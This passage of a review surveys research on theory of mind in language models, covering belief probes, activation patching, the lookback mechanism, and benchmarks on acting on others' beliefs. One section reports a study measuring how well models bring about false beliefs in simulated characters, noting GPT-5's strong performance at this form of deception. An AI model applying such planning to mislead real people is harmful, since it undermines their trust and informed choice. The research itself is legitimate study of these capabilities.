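One could make the model predict the user again. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) give a model a question and an assistant's answer, then have it write the user's next message. That message should mention leaving at half past two if Priya has not seen the change, and leaving earlier if she has.

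## How a network stores and retrieves a character's belief

A model that correctly predicts where David will look for the wine may have kept track of what he saw, or it may have used a shortcut. Researchers can examine the computation that produced the answer if the model is openly available.

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, and each layer updates those numbers. Attention heads add information from the lists of earlier tokens, so the numbers for the last word of a story can reflect what happened in its first sentence. Researchers study this internal activity mainly by reading the numbers with probes and replacing some of them through patching.

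### Reading Noor's belief with a probe

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories like one about a barista called Noor. She fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. In one version she sees the swap, and in the other she doesn't. Each story ends with a statement about the pitcher, which may be true for Noor, true in reality, both or neither:

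| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True according to Noor | True in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | Yes | No |

The researchers gave these texts to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a tuned model, and recorded the activity of each attention head at the final token. They then trained a probe on each head to compute

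probability that the statement is true for Noor = σ(w · x + b)

where *x* is the head's activity, *w* and *b* are numbers that training adjusts, and σ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. If the probe beats guessing on stories it was not trained on, *x* contains information about the character's belief.

Many attention heads contained information about reality, and the best probe for it was 97.8% accurate. Probes for the character's belief did no better than chance on most heads, but did better on a group in the middle layers, with the best averaging 78.3%.

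A probe of this kind can only add up evidence. If a head recorded separately whether Noor saw the swap and which milk the statement named, no weighted sum of the two facts would get all four rows of the table right, because "almond milk" is right if she saw the swap and "oat milk" is right if she missed it. The best sum would get three rows right, or 75%, by handling one version of the story perfectly and the other no better than guessing. The actual probe scored 78.3% and did about equally well on true beliefs (80.7%) and false ones (76.2%), so the model had probably combined the two facts already. It could still have done this through a learned link between "does not see" and the original contents, without working out what Noor believes.

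### Information that a model holds but may not use

A probe's success shows that information is present, but later layers may not use it. The same problem affects studies of what attention heads attend to. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes that attention patterns are not enough to show what causes an answer. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) study what models themselves treat as true. They also test separately whether a representation is accurate and whether it affects behaviour.

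To test whether the model uses its stored information about beliefs, Zhu and colleagues steered it by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the activity of 16 attention heads while it answered questions about the stories. They took most of the patterns from their probes, each of which defines a direction in which the activity changes as a statement becomes more likely to be true. The table gives Mistral's accuracy on questions about what the character believes, and the last column counts only scenarios in which it got both versions right.

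| Change to the activity | True belief | False belief | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "true in reality" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "true for the character but false in reality" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Pushing the activity towards "true for the character" barely changed the answers, although the probe could decode the character's belief from that activity. Zhu and colleagues suggest that information about reality may have outweighed the change. The probe's accuracy did not predict whether pushing along its direction would change the answers.

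The direction that separated the character's belief from reality doubled false-belief accuracy. It also raised false-belief accuracy on ToMi, a dataset with quite different stories, from 63.8% to 71.0%, and hardly changed Mistral's score on a general knowledge test.

Steering worked less well on a second model, DeepSeek-7B-Chat. It raised false-belief accuracy from 47% to 74%, but true-belief accuracy fell from 73% to 63%, and the share of scenarios with both answers right rose only from 37% to 38%. Steering seems mainly to have made the model more likely to answer that the character was mistaken.

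### Reality in the early layers, beliefs in the middle ones

Both of those models had been instruction-tuned. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) applied similar probes to 12 models from the Llama 2 and Pythia families, including base models.

Probes could generally read the true state of the world from the first layers onwards. Information about the character's belief appeared in the middle layers, and larger models had more of it. Probes reached about 80% accuracy on the 13-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2, but only about 60% on a Pythia model of similar size. Bortoletto and colleagues think this is probably because Llama 2 was trained on nearly seven times as many tokens. The Llama 2 result suggests that pretraining alone can give a model information about characters' beliefs.

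Tuning raised the probes' accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but made little difference in the 70-billion-parameter version. Probes don't depend on the model's ability to write an answer in the right format, so tuning apparently changed the smaller model's internal activity as well as how it answers. However, a tuned model may be more likely to assess whether a statement is correct, which would make the information easier for probes to read at the end of the text.

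As a check, the researchers retrained the probes on randomly shuffled labels, and accuracy fell to chance. This shows that the probes weren't simply memorising examples, but they could still have used a surface cue correlated with the real labels. The results for the smallest Pythia model suggest that there was such a cue. Probes decoded what was actually true in the story from this model with 95% accuracy, although the model itself scored close to chance on Drożdż and Heilbron's stories about tidying a room. The probes may have relied on something simpler than an understanding of the situation, such as which milk the text mentioned last.

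Information about characters' beliefs was also fragile. Adding ten random tokens before the statement, or adding a second, irrelevant statement, lowered the accuracy of the probes for belief. So did a note saying that the statement was about the end of the story, which should have made the task clearer. The probes for reality stayed at about 95% accuracy or higher.

Bortoletto and colleagues also improved the models' answers by steering. They averaged the difference in activity between right and wrong answers and added this average to the activity on new stories. In the 13-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2, the share of scenarios in which the model got both beliefs right rose from 35% to 66%, so steering did more than shift the model from one answer to the other.

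### Damaging a few parameters

Researchers can also look for the cause of an ability by damaging part of the network. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each parameter affected a model's loss on belief stories and excluded those that mattered most for ordinary text, which left at most 50 parameters per million. They replaced each of these with the average value of the other parameters in its group, then tested the model on Kosinski's published stories, including the true-belief controls.

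The average score fell from 66.9% to 43.4% for the 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen 2.5, and from 61.7% to 49.0% for the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3. Damaging random parameters had no such effect. These figures overstate the typical damage, because Wu and colleagues tried many set sizes for each model and reported the most harmful one. Even so, the score of the tuned version of the same Qwen model stayed at 38%.

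Damaging these parameters also made most of the models worse at repeating a passage word for word and at answering general knowledge questions, so the drop in belief scores doesn't show that the parameters contain the model's theory of mind. Wu and colleagues traced the harm to the way models keep track of word order. Most of the models they tested use rotary position embedding, which marks each token's position by rotating the numbers that attention compares. The damage disrupted this system, so attention went to the wrong tokens. In Jamba, which doesn't use rotary position embedding, they found no set of parameters that significantly lowered the belief scores when damaged.

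The experiment therefore shows that these models need information about word positions to answer belief questions, which is unsurprising because the order of events determines who knows what. Someone reading a novel with its pages shuffled would also lose track of the characters' beliefs, even though the reader's theory of mind is not contained in the page numbers.

### Swapping activity between two stories

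Patching can show more precisely what a piece of activity contributes. For *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote stories in which two characters each fill an opaque container. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. When asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model should answer "beer".

If Bob is replaced with David in the story but the question is still about Bob, the right answer is "unknown". The researchers ran the model on both stories and copied its activity for the character from the Bob run into the David run. The answer changed from "unknown" to "beer". This copying, called patching, showed that the answer depended on that activity, while a probe could have shown only that the activity contained information about Bob.

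*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks, calls causal tests like this the gold standard for finding where a computation takes place. But *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* warns that they can mislead when researchers search for a small part of the activity that produces the expected change, because they may find one that the model doesn't normally use in that way. Prakash and colleagues did search for such parts, but they got similar results when they copied all of a token's activity, which requires no search.

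### The lookback mechanism

Prakash and colleagues used patching to work out how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, answers these questions. They call the process a lookback, because the model stores information at one token and returns for it when a later token requires it. Here is how it finds the answer to "What does Carla believe the cup contains?":

1. The model labels each character, container and drink by its order in the story. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, while Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second. The labels for characters and containers are at their own tokens in layers 20 to 34.
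2. It copies the labels of each character and container to the drink that goes with them. In layers 33 to 38, the token "coffee" holds the labels "second character" and "second container", along with its own label, "second drink".
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the model copies their labels to the final token by layer 34. This copy acts as a pointer. It matches the labels stored at "coffee", and the model retrieves the label "second drink".
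4. The final token holds "second drink" in layers 34 to 52. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses this label as another pointer and retrieves the word "coffee".

The matching relies on ordinary attention. A head computes one list of numbers, *q*, from the final token and another, *k*, from each earlier token. The weight it gives to an earlier token is proportional to

exp( q · k / √d )

where *d* is the length of each list. When the labels match, q · k is large. Suppose the value inside the brackets is 5 for "coffee" and 1 for "beer". If these were the only two tokens, "coffee" would get e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + e¹), or about 98% of the weight, and the head would bring forward mostly what is stored there.

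Prakash and colleagues suggest why training might lead to this arrangement. A model reading a story can't predict which question will follow, so working out the answer to every possible one would be wasteful. Storing labels beside the information lets it find whichever fact it later needs. The same would apply to ordinary text, where the next sentence might be about any of the characters. This is a plausible account of how next-token prediction could produce the mechanism, but the researchers did not test it by following a model through training.

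### An answer that matches neither story

To check that the final token holds "second drink" before it holds "coffee", the researchers used a second story with the order reversed and new drinks:

| Story and change | Answer about Carla's cup |
|---|---|
| Original: Bob fills the bottle with beer, then Carla fills the cup with coffee | Coffee |
| Second story: Carla fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with another new drink | Tea |
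| Original, with the final token's activity copied from the second story after layer 56 | Tea |
| Original, with the final token's activity copied from the second story in layers 34 to 52 | Beer |

The lookback mechanism predicts the answer "beer", even though that is not the right answer to either story and the second story doesn't mention beer. In layers 34 to 52, the copied activity means "first drink", because Carla's tea comes first in the second story. The first drink in the original story is Bob's beer, so the model answers "beer". After layer 56, the model has already retrieved the word itself, so the copied activity produces "tea". The researchers ran each experiment on 80 cases. All 80 gave the predicted answer after layer 56, and the earlier layers also consistently showed the predicted switch to the other drink.

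In another test, the two stories contained the same sentences in opposite order. The researchers replaced the activity for "beer" in the original story with the activity for "beer" in the reversed story, and did the same for "coffee". Each word stayed the same, but its order labels changed. Making this replacement in layers 33 to 38 switched the answer to the other drink, as the mechanism predicts.

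### When one character can see the other

In the stories described so far, Bob cannot know what is in Carla's cup. A question about Bob and the cup combines the labels "first character" and "second container", which match neither drink, and the right answer is "unknown". Prakash and colleagues then added the sentences "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Now Bob should believe the cup contains coffee.

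The researchers found evidence of an extra lookback in these stories. They took a story in which Bob couldn't see Carla and copied in activity from a version in which he could. Whether this changed the answer from "unknown" to "coffee" depended on the layer and on which tokens they replaced:

| Tokens replaced | Layers in which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentence about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
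| The question and answer | After 31 |
| All of these | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, replacing the tokens worked only when both sets were replaced together. Prakash and colleagues infer that the sentence about who can see whom gets its own label, and that the later tokens receive a matching copy. Changing only one copy breaks the match.

The researchers are less sure what the model retrieves through this match. Their results are consistent with the model retrieving Carla's order label, which would let it look up what she knows when the question is about Bob. Because each story had only two characters, they couldn't rule out other possibilities.

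### Retrieval and word association

The lookback results are strong evidence that, at least for these stories, models don't answer through superficial word associations. An association between "Carla", "cup" and "coffee" can't explain why activity from a story about tea makes the model answer "beer". The stories also combine 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents, so the model can't have memorised most of the combinations. Although it learned the procedure from statistics, the procedure works on new material.

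This shows more about retrieval than about theory of mind, because each container is filled only once and so no character in these stories has a false belief. Without the sentences about who can see whom, a model can answer correctly by remembering who filled what. The same lookbacks would work for a question that isn't about belief, such as "What did Carla put in the cup?"

The prompt also supplies some of the information the model needs to answer correctly. It states that characters form beliefs only when they act or observe, and it instructs the model to answer "unknown" if a character has no belief. The sentences about visibility state who can see whom. A model could retrieve beliefs reliably and still fail to infer what a character knows, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did with transparent containers.

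Prakash and colleagues repeated some of their tests on stories like the one about Noor, which do include false beliefs. They found similar lookbacks in similar layers, but the labels occupied different parts of the model's activity, so the model may not use one shared format for all stories. They describe this evidence as preliminary. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026), a separate study of false-belief prompts, found that 26 heads that retrieve information in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct contributed partly to the answers.

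The experiments on the main stories used only items that Llama-3-70B-Instruct had answered correctly, so the results explain the model's successes and not its mistakes. This restriction excluded few items, since the model scored 95% without the sentences about visibility and 92% with them. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct used the same mechanism on the two-character stories. With three characters, all three models could answer when nobody saw anyone else, but none could do so consistently when the story said who could see whom.

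All three models are tuned, so these experiments can't show that pretraining alone produces lookbacks. The base version of Qwen2.5-14B would be a good model to test, because it scored 86.5% on the stories without visibility, though only 43.3% on those with it. There is already some evidence from base models. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* used patching in three base models to separate the part of the activity that holds a believed value from the part that selects between belief and reality. *Mechanist* (2026) found attention heads that support belief tracking in the Pythia models, which are only pretrained, and reported that these heads formed as the ability developed.

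## Stating what others believe versus acting on it

A model can represent someone's belief, and even state it correctly, without using it to decide what to do. For example, a chatbot might correctly answer that Priya has not seen the change to her calendar, yet help her plan to leave at 2:30 for a meeting that now starts at 2:00. It would still pass a Sally-Anne-style belief test, because its answer about what Priya has seen is correct.

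Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025, first released in December 2024) that most theory-of-mind tests are broken for language models because a model may predict what somebody will do without taking it into account when it acts. We assume that people who can do the first will also do the second. The paper's terms for these abilities are *literal* theory of mind, for predicting other agents, and *functional* theory of mind, for adapting one's behaviour to them.

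### A partner who always plays rock

Suppose a model *i* plays *T* rounds of a game with partners −*i*, beginning in state *s*₁. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Riemer and colleagues define the literal loss as

L_literal(s₁, π̂⁻ⁱ, π⁻ⁱ, T) = D( φ(a₁⁻ⁱ, …, a_T⁻ⁱ), φ(â₁⁻ⁱ, …, â_T⁻ⁱ) )

where π⁻ⁱ is the partners' real policy, π̂⁻ⁱ is the model's approximation of it, *a* stands for the actions the partners took, and *â* for the actions the model predicted. The function φ picks out what to compare, which may be the actions themselves or the beliefs, goals or emotions behind them. D measures the distance between the two. The functional measure is regret, the reward that the model missed by not playing as well as possible against these partners:

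Δ_functional(s₁, πⁱ, π⁻ⁱ, T) = Σ (rₜⁱ* − rₜⁱ), summed over rounds t = 1 to T

Here *r*\* is the best possible player's reward and *r* is the model's. Neither definition requires the model to contain an explicit description of anyone's mental state.

In the first experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, the best strategy is to choose paper, which earns 1 point per round. A player that chooses evenly among the three moves averages 0, so its regret is 1 point per round. Choosing evenly is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent, but a poor one against an opponent that has played rock fifty times in a row.

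The base version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters predicted its partner's move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had always played the winning reply to its prediction, it would have drawn or lost only when the prediction was wrong, scoring 1 or 2 points less than a win. Its regret would have been only about 0.032 × 1.5 = 0.048 points per round. Its actual regret was 0.97, almost the same as for random play.

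| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had acted on them | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, instruction-tuned | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |

At all three sizes of Llama 2, the base model predicted better than the chat model but had slightly higher regret, although the margins of error for regret overlap.

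Pretraining teaches a model to continue patterns, which readily explains the high prediction scores. To get a prediction, the researchers gave the model a record of the game that stopped just before the partner's next move. After dozens of lines that all end in "rock", the model only has to continue the pattern. This could also explain the poor play, because the record includes the model's own earlier moves, and if those were mixed, the most natural continuation is more mixed play.

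Telling the model what its partner would do did not solve the problem. Riemer and colleagues gave a tuned Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters the partner's actual next move, and labelled the three options with arbitrary letters. The model's regret was 0.24, and 0.15 when the prompt also stressed maximising its score. When they removed the record of earlier rounds, regret rose to 1.28, which is worse than random play. The model was apparently repeating what had won before instead of working out the winning reply from the rules.

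The prompt supplied the only fact about the partner that mattered, so this failure has little to do with other minds. Success in this game would not show much about minds either, because the learning program that beat the Llama 2 and Mixtral models only tracks which moves have led to rewards. It would do equally well with a slot machine. To connect functional theory of mind with belief, researchers need tasks in which the right action depends on what somebody doesn't know.

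### Mouldy crisps

*How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (Zhou, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early task of this kind. In one story, Owen leaves before Nathan moves a suit from a cupboard to a basket, and both men plan to use the suit soon. On stories like this, GPT-4 in the summer of 2023 correctly answered 93% of questions about where a character would look for the object, but only 50% of questions about which character it would most like to help with information about the object. Guessing would score 26% on the second type of question.

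*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses much shorter stories and avoids words like "sees" and "thinks". In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each of the 1,147 stories has three questions, each with two possible answers. For Mary's story, they are whether she is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and whether paying would be reasonable. The study first appeared in October 2024, and a later version includes newer models.

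| Model | Released | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
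| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Several models scored far below 50% on the last question, so they were making a consistent error, judging Mary as if she knew what the reader knows. GPT-4o made the same mistake in a story about Emily, who hides a venomous snake in her toolbox. When asked what a neighbour would do on seeing her carry the box, it reasoned step by step that the neighbour would avoid the snake, without considering that the neighbour couldn't know about it.

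The wording may account for some of the errors. "Was that reasonable?" can mean "given what Mary knew" or "given the facts", and buying mouldy food is unreasonable given the facts. When a story opens with mould, readers also expect somebody to find it. Both would tend to mislead people too, but Gu and colleagues report that people were more consistent across the three questions than the models.

Models also predicted behaviour much better in stories about ineffective healthcare products than in other stories, possibly because safety training makes them more careful with medical topics. A model's performance should not vary so much if it applied one general method to all the stories.

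### Hints for a friend and an eavesdropper

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts a board game in which players must act on what others know. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords in a fixed order, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, Alice receives a code, such as 2-3-4, and gives a public hint for each digit, such as "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and an eavesdropper, Eve, each guess the code, and then everyone sees it. Eve doesn't know the keywords, but she gradually learns what kind of word goes with each digit. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice, and win if they last eight turns.

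The researchers recorded ten games between human pairs and a model playing Eve, then replayed Alice's hints with models in Bob's place. The human players won 40% of the games, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking won 17%, and GPT-4o won 3%. Ten games are too few for a precise comparison, but GPT-4o's 17.3 wrong guesses, against 11 for the human Bobs, suggest a real difference.

When simple programs that chose words from lists of word similarities played both Alice and Bob, they outplayed the language models that Lupu and colleagues tested. The same programs lost every game when paired with a human Alice. They could play well only with a partner whose associations resembled their own.

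Lupu and colleagues also asked models playing Alice to predict Eve's guess. Eve found the code on about 52% of turns, but every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that she would find it nearly every time. This included the reasoning models o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Stressing that Eve did not know the keywords did not improve the predictions. The researchers conclude that the newer models failed to take Eve's perspective.

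The numbers alone are weaker evidence than they look, because the right code is usually the best single prediction of Eve's guess if she finds it about half the time, given that there are 24 possible codes. The models' explanations of the first turn are better evidence. Eve has no earlier hints then and can only guess at random. Only Llama pointed this out, although its predictions were less accurate than those of the other models.

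In another test, the researchers asked a model playing Eve to guess the keywords. In a separate prompt, they revealed the keywords and asked what Eve had thought they were. Most models usually gave something other than the real keywords, so their answers allowed for Eve having been wrong. No model reproduced its own earlier guess more than 10% of the time. Matching that guess was hard because the model had no record of it, whereas a person would remember their own guess.

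### From beliefs to actions and back

A person who expects Jason to avoid a box of oranges because he dislikes them can also infer, on seeing him walk past a box, that he probably dislikes what he thinks is inside. Muchovej and colleagues asked whether GPT-4o uses a single causal model both to predict actions and to explain them, whether or not that model resembles a human one. They ran the tests in November 2024 and first published the results in 2025.

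In their first scenario, Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The researchers varied the real contents, Jason's beliefs about them and his tastes, which gave 9 × 9 × 3 = 243 combinations. Walking to the basket makes sense only if Jason thinks the box contains nothing but fruit he dislikes. GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with rules that accounted for his beliefs, his desires and the effort of walking. Simpler rules fit less well, including "he always opens the box", which gives the same prediction as the full set in 85% of cases.

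The second scenario has the same logical structure. Jason is at a foreign film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and he has beliefs about which is a romance and which is an action film. If GPT-4o applied one abstract model to both scenarios, its answers should match closely. The correlations between them were:

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two scenarios |
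|---|---|
| Jason's beliefs | 0.78 |
| Jason's next action | 0.48 |
| His beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |
| Jason's desires | 0.18 |

Muchovej and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o would predict an action when given the beliefs and preferences it had inferred from that action. For example, if it inferred from Jason's walk to the basket that he disliked oranges and believed the box held only oranges, it should predict the same walk when given that dislike and belief. In both scenarios, GPT-4o did this less reliably than a consistent model would.

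The evidence supports Muchovej and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o lacked a fully consistent model. Their stronger claim, that its predictions were unrelated to its inferences, goes too far, because the two can agree imperfectly and still be related. The scenarios may also be less equivalent than they seem. A sensible person might accept fifty steps to get the right fruit but not an 85-minute delay to see the right film. Muchovej and colleagues deliberately did not use human answers as the standard, which avoids requiring a humanlike method but leaves open how consistent people would be.

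### Making Olivia believe something false

In most of these tests, the model still only answers questions. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether models can bring about beliefs by moving people and objects. In one task, the goal is for Olivia to believe the laptop is in the break room while she is in the cafeteria and the laptop is in reception. The solution is to take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. If the model moves the laptop before Olivia leaves, she sees it go and knows it is no longer in the break room.

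Each model attempted 600 tasks with up to three such goals combined. For comparison, the researchers turned each task into a story in which the goals had already been met, and asked the model what each character believed and where everything was. A model passed this version only if it answered every question correctly. The table shows the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| | Answering questions | Bringing about the beliefs |
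|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 10% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 77% | 80% |
| People | – | 55% |

GPT-5 had no significant gap between the two versions, and it was the only model that clearly beat the human participants. But it brought about the beliefs in 74 tasks whose questions it answered wrongly, and failed to bring them about in 62 tasks whose questions it answered correctly. If its successes in the two versions were unrelated, we would expect it to pass both in about 269 tasks, and it passed both in 276. Its success in answering a task's questions was therefore almost no help in predicting whether it could bring about the beliefs in that task.

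People and models both did better when all the beliefs were true. Creating a false belief takes more planning, because the model also has to keep someone from seeing the truth. Slater and colleagues see the greater difficulty of deception as mildly encouraging for safety. However, the drop in performance on false beliefs was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other capable models. The characters also went wherever the model sent them, which people outside a laboratory would not do.

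### Why knowledge and action come apart

Next-token training could produce such a gap because it rewards accurate description, not winning. A base model that plays rock, paper, scissors at random may be giving a realistic continuation of a badly played game, and its training doesn't favour a continuation in which it wins. This explanation fits the Llama 2 results but not the SimpleToM results. Answering "What will Mary do next?" is a matter of description, just as answering "Is Mary aware of the mould?" is, and human writing is full of descriptions of what people do.

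SimpleToM's results fit better with the idea that models fail to identify when a belief is relevant. Asking whether Mary is aware of the mould mentions her knowledge directly, whereas a model asked what she will do must infer that her knowledge matters. When Gu and colleagues included models' own answers about what the character knew in the prompt, accuracy at predicting behaviour rose from 49.5% to 82.8% for GPT-4o and from 67.0% to 96.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state had little effect. Zhou and colleagues also found that hints about the relevant belief brought models close to human performance, and that GPT-4 improved from 50% to 71% when prompted to anticipate the difficulties each character might face.

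Even so, the reminder raised GPT-4o's accuracy at judging behaviour only from 15.3% to 42.2%, so failing to notice the belief was only part of the problem. It also can't explain why Claude and Gemini struggled to mislead Olivia, since their instructions named the belief they had to produce. General difficulty with planning is a better explanation. A model can answer questions one at a time, but it has to satisfy all the goals at once, and every subject's success rate fell as the number of goals increased. The Llama 3 model that lost points after being told its partner's next move had a similar weakness.

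People also know things about each other without acting on them. Someone may know that a colleague missed a meeting and still refer to what "we" decided there. In the study by Slater and colleagues, participants who had passed two practice tasks still failed 45% of the false-belief tasks. People did so badly in a text-only pilot that the researchers gave them a visual version. Failing to act on another person's belief doesn't prove that someone can't attribute it, since otherwise many of these people would lack theory of mind.

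This is a good reason not to treat every failure to act as missing knowledge, but it is a weaker reason when the task is easy for people. Few people would need to be reminded that Mary can't see through a Pringles can. Zhou and colleagues checked about 80 of their stories with 20 people, and in each story at least 17 agreed on whom to help.

### Reasoning models and agents up to 2026

Training models to reason before answering has narrowed the gap on some tasks. Riemer and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1. Against a partner that always made the same move in rock, paper, scissors, its regret was 0.07, slightly better than the learning program's. Yet it correctly predicted the partner's move only 64% of the time, so it acted better than its predictions would suggest. Against a partner that responded to its moves, its regret rose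 to 0.91.

GPT-5's results also depend heavily on the task. It could bring about a false belief as reliably as it could answer questions about one, but on SimpleToM it was 34 points worse at predicting a character's behaviour than at identifying what the character knew. The goals in the first task stated the beliefs outright, so the difference is consistent with the explanation that models often fail to detect when a belief matters.

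Newer scores don't show steady progress. In October 2026, Chung and colleagues reported scores of 49.7% for GPT-5.6-Luna, 55.2% for a GPT-3.5 model and 67.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a selection of SimpleToM questions. These scores combine different kinds of question, so they don't measure the gap itself. They also aren't comparable with the scores from Gu and colleagues, who found an average of 24.4% for GPT-3.5. The model version, the choice of questions and the format may all have contributed to the difference between the two GPT-3.5 results.

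*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports the largest recent gap between stating what others believe and acting on it. Its agents work together in a simulated 3D household, where each has private information and limited opportunities to communicate. On the hardest tasks, seven frontier models correctly answered an average of 45.0% of direct questions about beliefs, but all scored 0.0% for reliably completing tasks. The benchmark adds harder tasks as models improve, so this score doesn't mean that agents always fail to cooperate. The researchers traced 93% of the failures they examined to problems such as withholding information a partner needed, sending it to the wrong agent, or ignoring what a partner was unable to do.

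## When belief tracking appears: model size and training checkpoints

Testing a finished model can show that training produced an ability, but not when the ability appeared or how large the model had to be. To find out, researchers compare models of different sizes and test copies saved during pretraining. Several teams did this in 2026, most of them with the set of 192 passages that includes the story of David's wine.

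### What open models make possible

Much of the early evidence came from closed models such as text-davinci-002, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat the experiments.

Two families of open models, whose developers published checkpoints and training data, have been especially useful. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, includes models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on about 300 billion tokens. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, includes models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the three smallest sizes were trained on roughly 4 to 5 trillion tokens.

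Researchers can search this data for the possible source of a model's answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the OLMoTrace tool to find training documents that shared phrases with OLMo 2's answers to moral questions. For answers in English, 96.4% of the documents came from pretraining and 2.8% from post-training. But pretraining text makes up nearly all the data, so most matches would probably come from it anyway. A shared phrase also doesn't show that the document caused the answer.

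Kouwenhoven and colleagues used the published data to check whether the models had been trained on the test. They compared the 192 passages with 437,000 post-training examples for OLMo 2 and 3 million for OLMo 3, and found no copies. For pretraining, they excluded sources that were unlikely to contain the stories, such as code, and looked up the dataset's known web addresses in the index of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The index had seven entries for these addresses, but none of the archived pages contained the stories. This search could have missed a copy posted elsewhere, and the training text almost certainly includes other stories like Sally and Anne's.

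### Forty-one models

Trott and colleagues tested 41 base and tuned models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. Fourteen responded to what the character had seen, all in the right direction. That count is conservative because the researchers used a stricter threshold to account for running 41 tests. Average accuracy was 56.4%. The best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people.

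The researchers then tried to predict each model's accuracy from its number of parameters, its number of training tokens and whether it was instruction-tuned. Together these explained 44% of the variation, but only the number of parameters was a significant predictor. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 8 percentage points.

Extending that trend in a straight line from the average score gives a poor forecast, that a model would need to be about 2,000 times as large as a typical one in the sample to match people. Many of the small models were close to guessing, and including them may make the trend look flatter than it is for capable models. Larger models also don't always score higher. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 beat the 32-billion-parameter version. Trott and colleagues also tested seven larger models, most with about 70 billion parameters. All seven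 responded to what the character had seen, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%, and none beat the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

No model fully accounted for people's answers. As in the earlier study of GPT-3, what the character had seen affected those answers in ways that the models' log-odds did not capture. The best model's log-odds explained 26% of the variation in people's answers across passages. Larger models generally predicted the answers better, so a still better model might explain more of the variation. Trott and colleagues did not test the strongest closed models, so their results don't set a limit on what those models can do.

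### Larger models and the starting place

In the 17 models that Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested, larger size strongly improved accuracy on false beliefs but reduced it on true ones, a difference that an overall score can hide. The table shows this for OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining, averaged over both wordings of the last sentence. Its last two columns show how often the model favoured the place where the object started.

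| Parameters | False beliefs correct | True beliefs correct | Overall | Starting place, if the character missed the move | Starting place, if the character saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 27% | 76% | 52% | 27% | 24% |
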